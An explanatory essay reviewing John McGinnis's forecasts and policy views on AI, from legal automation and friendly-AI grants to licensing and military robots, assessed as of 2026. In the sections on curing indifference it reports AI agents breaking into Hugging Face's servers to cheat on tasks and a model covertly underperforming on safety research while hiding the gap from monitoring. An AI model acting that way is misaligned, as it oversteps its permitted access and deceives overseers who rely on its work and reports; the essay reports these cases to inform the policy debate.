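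Other scholars, including Gillian Hadfield and Larry Ribstein, expected laws against practicing law without a license to slow this down. McGinnis and Pearce replied that these laws had already failed to stop online services. In 2011 LegalZoom, which sells legal documents to the public, set up more than a fifth of California's new limited liability companies. Lawyers' ethics rules allowed them to use such software and sometimes required it.

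Terry (2014), in *Forewarned is Forearmed*, found the article convincing about the scale of the change but thought it too quick to treat doubters as fearful. She wanted more discussion of the dangers that people may not know what assumptions an algorithm contains and that those with the most experience or power may learn to game it.

McGinnis also expected engineers to gain influence at lawyers' expense, and politics to become friendlier to markets and more attentive to evidence. Freedom to Tinker's *If Robots Replace Lawyers, Will Politics Calm Down?* (2014), a reply on a technology policy blog, called this half right. Its author, who had trained as a lawyer, agreed that numbers would matter more, but mostly at the edges of ideological disputes. He added that someone still has to turn every policy into legal text, which keeps lawyers central. He also doubted that computers would match a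 good lawyer at drawing analogies and inventing hypothetical cases.

### The forecasts in 2026

McGinnis and Pearce correctly predicted most of what machines would be able to do, but they were too cautious about briefs. Language models can now write a readable brief or memo in minutes, and the main legal databases answer questions in ordinary English. Law firms rarely publish how they draft, so it is harder to tell whether software writes the first draft of most business documents. The profession's rules have not blocked the technology, and in 2024 the American Bar Association issued ethics guidance that lets lawyers use generative AI if they protect client secrets and check its work.

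They had stressed that machines make fewer mistakes than people when sorting documents because machines don't get tired or bored. They did not foresee that language models would sometimes invent cases that sound real. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing decisions made up by ChatGPT, and other courts have since caught many more such filings. A lawyer who has to check every citation saves less time than the forecasts implied.

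McGinnis's predictions about lawyers' careers have been less accurate so far. He expected the slump in law schools to deepen and some schools to close. A few did close, including those at Valparaiso and Whittier, but applications later recovered and rose sharply in 2025. Journeyman lawyers have not disappeared, but this is weak evidence against his prediction because software that can do much of their work is only a few years old.

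His confidence in the top lawyers may prove the bigger mistake. He supported it by pointing out that a good chess player working with a good computer could often beat the best computers. That is no longer true, because the strongest chess programs now gain almost nothing from human help. If the same happens in legal analysis, the best lawyers will have to rely on the work McGinnis thought machines could not do, such as appearing in court and winning a client's trust.

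## What has he said government should do about AI, and how has it held up?

McGinnis published *Accelerating AI* in April 2010 in the online companion to Northwestern's law review. Newspapers had begun to report fears that AI might escape human control and that computer-driven weapons would make war more destructive. He thought both fears were exaggerated, and he proposed public funding of friendly AI instead of the bans and heavy regulation they might prompt.

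### Why he took strong AI seriously

McGinnis used "strong AI" to mean a machine with the general human capacity for abstract thought and problem solving. He expected such a machine to surpass human ability soon after matching it, because the methods used to build the machine could also improve it. He thought that whether anyone could build one depended on philosophy, hardware and software.

The philosophical assumption is functionalism, the view that thinking does not require a brain or any other particular material, so a computer could do it. John Searle had objected with a thought experiment in which a man in a room, who knows no Chinese, follows written instructions for answering Chinese questions with Chinese characters. The man gives good answers but understands none of them, and Searle thought a computer would be in the same position. McGinnis preferred the reply that the man and his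 instructions together do understand. Philosophers still argue about this, but the policy question hardly depends on it, since a machine that only behaves intelligently could help or harm people as much as one that thinks.

McGinnis based his hardware forecast on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 months to two years. He expected computers to match the capacity of a human brain between 2025 and 2030, or by mid-century if growth slowed. He admitted that software posed "daunting challenges", but pointed out that computers had beaten the best chess players since 1997 and could already drive a car through city traffic. He thought it natural that AI would master formal problems before messier ones. He claimed only that strong AI was plausible, and this part of the essay has aged well.

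### Why he rejected a ban

Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, agreed that such machines were coming but drew the opposite conclusion. In a widely discussed 2000 Wired article, he proposed relinquishment, or giving up research that could lead to strong AI, because people would not be able to control it.

McGinnis replied that no government could turn this into a workable law. He argued that if one country gave up AI on its own, its rivals would gain a military advantage. A treaty would face the problem that Iran and North Korea had already posed for nuclear arms control. Inspectors would also have a harder job, because a nuclear bomb requires a few known technologies and a large industrial plant, while many lines of research might lead to strong AI, and "Artificial intelligence research can be done in a garage." For the same reason, he doubted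 that a country could enforce a ban even on its own residents.

Joy had suggested that scientists swear an oath not to do such work. McGinnis thought many would refuse because they did not share Joy's fears, and that governments and private employers would give the rest strong reasons to break it. Even a scientist who wanted to keep the oath could not tell in advance which discoveries would advance AI.

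### Paying for friendly AI

If no one could stop AI research, McGinnis had to show that it need not end badly. He answered the fear of deliberate malice by arguing that a machine, unlike an evolved creature, has no inherited drive for power. But he allowed that developers might create such a drive by breeding AI systems through competition with each other, or that one might emerge unexpectedly from some line of research.

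He thought an indifferent AI, which might harm people while solving some other problem, was a greater danger than a malicious one. But he considered indifference "much more easily cured" than malice, because programmers could make a machine weigh human values in its decisions. He gave this argument only a few sentences, although much of his case depends on it.

McGinnis thought the government did not know enough to write rules for friendly AI or offer a prize for it, because nobody could define clear requirements for the rules or a clear goal for the prize. He instead proposed research grants like those of the National Institutes of Health. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that both advanced AI and included safeguards. The program would start small and grow if it got results.

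He wanted grants both to advance AI and to make it safer, because he hoped friendly AI would get ahead of other kinds and help defend against them. But the same grant could increase AI's power faster than its safety, and he offered no way to tell whether the safeguards were keeping up.

His other reason for public support was that AI could, he thought, help society judge every other new technology. When industry began burning fuel on a large scale, few people foresaw the danger of a warmer climate, and a scientist who warned of it as late as the 1930s seemed eccentric. Nanotechnology and biotechnology were developing much faster. AI might act as a "fire alarm" for their dangers and might also calm unjustified fears that would block useful inventions.

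This put McGinnis at odds with the Singularity Institute, which also thought relinquishment was infeasible but, by his reading, wanted the government to stay out of the field. He answered in a footnote that AI was "potentially friendly but not necessarily so", and that public money could help the friendly kind prevail. The two sides have since switched positions. Krishnamurthi (2026) points out in *It Can Kill Us All, So We Will Build It* that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, now supports a worldwide pause in AI development. McGinnis now wants less government involvement than he did in 2010.

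The essay did reach specialists in AI risk. In *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015), a survey of ways to handle advanced AI, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy cited McGinnis for the option of funding safe research instead of regulating the field.

### Robots on the battlefield

McGinnis also defended military AI. Chemical and biological weapons would be less useful against armies that relied on robots. Soldiers often kill to protect themselves, so an army that risked only machines could make more use of stun guns. He thought the technology would favor the United States, which he regarded as the best enforcer of peaceful rules. The laws of war would still apply, and the rule of proportionality might become stricter. It weighs harm to civilians against military need, and protecting a robot is a weaker need than protecting a soldier.

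But a government that risks no soldiers may go to war more readily. McGinnis compared a battle fought by robots with the same battle fought by people, so he left out battles that would happen only because robots could fight them.

He also predicted that robots might do most of the fighting in 20 or 25 years. Drones already cause a large share of the casualties in Ukraine, so he was right about the direction. Even with drones, the war has killed or wounded hundreds of thousands of soldiers. He could reply that people still fly most of the drones and infantry still hold the front, so armies have added robots without replacing their soldiers.

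### From ChatGPT to deregulation

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, McGinnis wrote about it in *What Humanity Adds*, published in Law & Liberty. He had asked it to defend *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court decision that freed corporations to spend money on elections. He found four of its five arguments excellent, but the fifth misstated the ruling. On policy, he asked how to keep retraining people and how to support the unemployed without encouraging idleness. He opposed a guaranteed income because he thought it discouraged work that gives meaning to people's lives.

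He ended with morality, which he saw as the one advantage people still had. In his view, machines had no conscience, and people would go on disagreeing about how to weigh the costs and benefits of a decision. That disagreement is a problem for his 2010 remedy for indifference, because whoever programs the machine has to choose whose weighting to use.

That spring Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked Congress for a federal agency to license and audit AI models. According to Fortune (2025), he was thinking particularly of models whose abilities could pose significant risks. McGinnis attacked the plan in Law & Liberty's *AI's Future*, which RealClearBooks listed on June 2, 2023. His main arguments were about incentives:

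- Investors would avoid companies that might not get a license, and established companies would handle the bureaucracy better than startups.
- An official who licensed a harmful product would get the blame, but nobody would notice a useful product that an official had blocked. Officials would therefore be too cautious.
- A detailed code would soon be out of date, while a vague standard would let regulators shut down almost anything.
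- Slower progress at home would help hostile countries and delay AI's help with dangers such as climate change.

He preferred to apply existing law, for example by making the owners of AI liable for discrimination it facilitates, and to let the industry develop best practices.

These are serious objections to licensing, although the one about startups depends on how large a project must be to need a license. By McGinnis's account, Altman wanted licenses for work "on a significant scale", which would exempt most small companies. Altman later dropped the idea. At a Senate hearing in 2025, he said that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous", according to an account quoted in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*.

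In the June essay, McGinnis also changed his position on existential risk. In 2010 he had treated indifference as a real danger that needed to be addressed, and had suggested defining friendly AI as AI that does no harm through "malevolence or stupidity". Now he found the idea of an indifferent AI that wipes out humanity "even stranger" than a malevolent one. "How could an AI simultaneously have a superintelligence and yet be so ignorant?" he asked. He added that any such threat was not imminent and that regulators should wait until they knew more. He did not mention public funding for friendly AI, which would have been one way for them to learn more.

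He left it out again two years later, in an essay that the blog Awesome Capital reposted as *America's Bet on AI* (2025). The essay praises three executive orders that President Trump signed in July 2025. One speeds up permits for data centers, another promotes exports of American AI to allies, and the third bars federal agencies from buying language models with built-in ideological filters. McGinnis wrote that the first order helped AI "more by deregulation than subsidization", because capital markets could supply the money. But he accepted some subsidy, since he also welcomed the export order, which lets the government help finance sales abroad. He hoped that AI would produce enough economic growth to ease the national debt, and he feared that China might master it first.

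His only known essay on AI from 2026, "The Scholar's Telescope", is about legal scholarship. According to the abstract in TaxProf Blog's *McGinnis* (2026), he would let scholars use AI extensively if they verify their important claims and can defend the main judgments themselves. He rejects naming AI as a coauthor. Like his 2023 view of regulation, this approach holds the user responsible and does not restrict the tool.

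Much of his position has therefore stayed the same since 2010. He still opposes bans and licensing, for the same military reasons, and still expects AI to help with other dangers. But he now thinks the danger from an AI indifferent to people barely makes sense, which may explain why he no longer proposes grants for research into preventing it. His remark about capital markets does not settle whether the grants are needed, because investors may fund more powerful AI without funding enough safety research.

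### Garages and data centers

The claim about garages looks weak today. In *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026), Fortune reported that the AI company Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That money will also pay for serving customers, but it is far more than the "institutions no richer than colleges" that McGinnis had in mind could afford.

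McGinnis argued that nobody could verify a ban because research cost so little. Only a few companies can now build the most capable models, and they need specialized chips and data centers that use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could find those much more easily than work done in a garage. He still argued in June 2023 that an international AI agency would have more trouble with verification than the international nuclear agency does.

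His best reply is that he limited part of the claim to "current levels of technology", and that inexpensive research still matters. A researcher can test a new idea on a small model, and anyone can download and modify the models that some companies release openly. Easier inspection also doesn't give governments a reason to agree to it. Krishnamurthi suggests that a country might even want AI capable of great global harm as a deterrent, like nuclear weapons. McGinnis's military argument against relinquishment is therefore still strong, although his cost argument no longer works for the leading models.

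### Is indifference easy to cure?

Krishnamurthi calls the problem of aligning AI with human values "extraordinarily difficult" and gives a recent example. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on very hard tasks created by Hugging Face, a company that makes tools and data for machine learning. The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers to cheat. The incident also suggests an answer to the question McGinnis asked in 2023. An AI that harms people may understand that its makers would object and still take the shortcut, if its training rewarded finishing the task.

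OpenAI described a different failure in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). When OpenAI presented a set of coding tasks as safety research, its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10 percent of the graded items. It completed about 16 percent on matched tasks presented as research into making AI more capable. The model's output did not disclose that its safety work was worse, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed it. An earlier model had shown almost no gap between the two sets of tasks.

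The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, so it did not reflect indifference. The model seems to have weighed values, as McGinnis wanted, and then acted on them secretly. OpenAI thought that openly refusing many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right. It found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, but could not identify the exact cause.

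In McGinnis's defense, he said only that indifference was easier to cure than malice. He also wrote that the key would be "to assure such programming", and OpenAI could not give that assurance. But developers do not program values into a model line by line. They train it on examples and rewards, and then have to test what it has learned. Curing indifference has turned out much harder than he expected, which strengthens his 2010 case for funding the research.

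### How long agents can work

In his 2025 essay, McGinnis measured progress by how long an AI agent could work competently without interruption. He estimated this at 20 to 30 minutes then, and expected it to reach several hours in 2026–27 and days or even weeks by the end of the decade.

METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models had reached up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on its newer, harder tasks. That is closer to what McGinnis expected for the end of the decade.

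McGinnis, however, had in mind the time an agent spends working, while METR counts the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in half its attempts. The model may finish much sooner. METR's tasks also mostly involve software. Few employers would call an agent competent if it failed half the time, and the tasks it can do reliably are shorter. By McGinnis's own standard, "several hours" may be about right.

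METR also found that this task length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. That speed makes McGinnis's advice to wait harder to defend. If a law took two years to pass and the trend continued, models would by then handle tasks about 100 times longer than when Congress began. He would say that this shows how quickly a detailed code goes out of date. That is a good reason to delay writing such a code, but it doesn't justify delaying research funding.

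### The grants that now exist

Governments have since tried something close to his 2010 proposal. In 2023 the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that awards grants through peer review, announced $10.9 million for research into safe AI, in partnership with the private funder Open Philanthropy. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million international fund for research on keeping AI systems under control. There is no sign that McGinnis's essay influenced either program.

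He had wanted a program that was "quite modest and inexpensive" at first, so the small sums are consistent with his proposal. But he also expected a successful program to grow, and the grants are still tiny compared with the budget of the National Institutes of Health, which spends more than $40 billion a year. Grants of this size cannot pay for training a leading model, and academics rarely get full access to companies' models. OpenAI's own staff noticed GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research. University grants are better suited to theory and small experiments.

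Britain's institute also weakens his 2023 claim that the government would struggle to attract experts. The institute has hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. However, it tests models and funds research, and has no licensing power.

Companies do their own safety work, which McGinnis could cite to support his later trust in industry. But they choose what to study and publish about their own products, and they have less reason to pay for findings that would help their competitors just as much. Public grants can fund the research companies leave out, without requiring the licensing agency he opposes.
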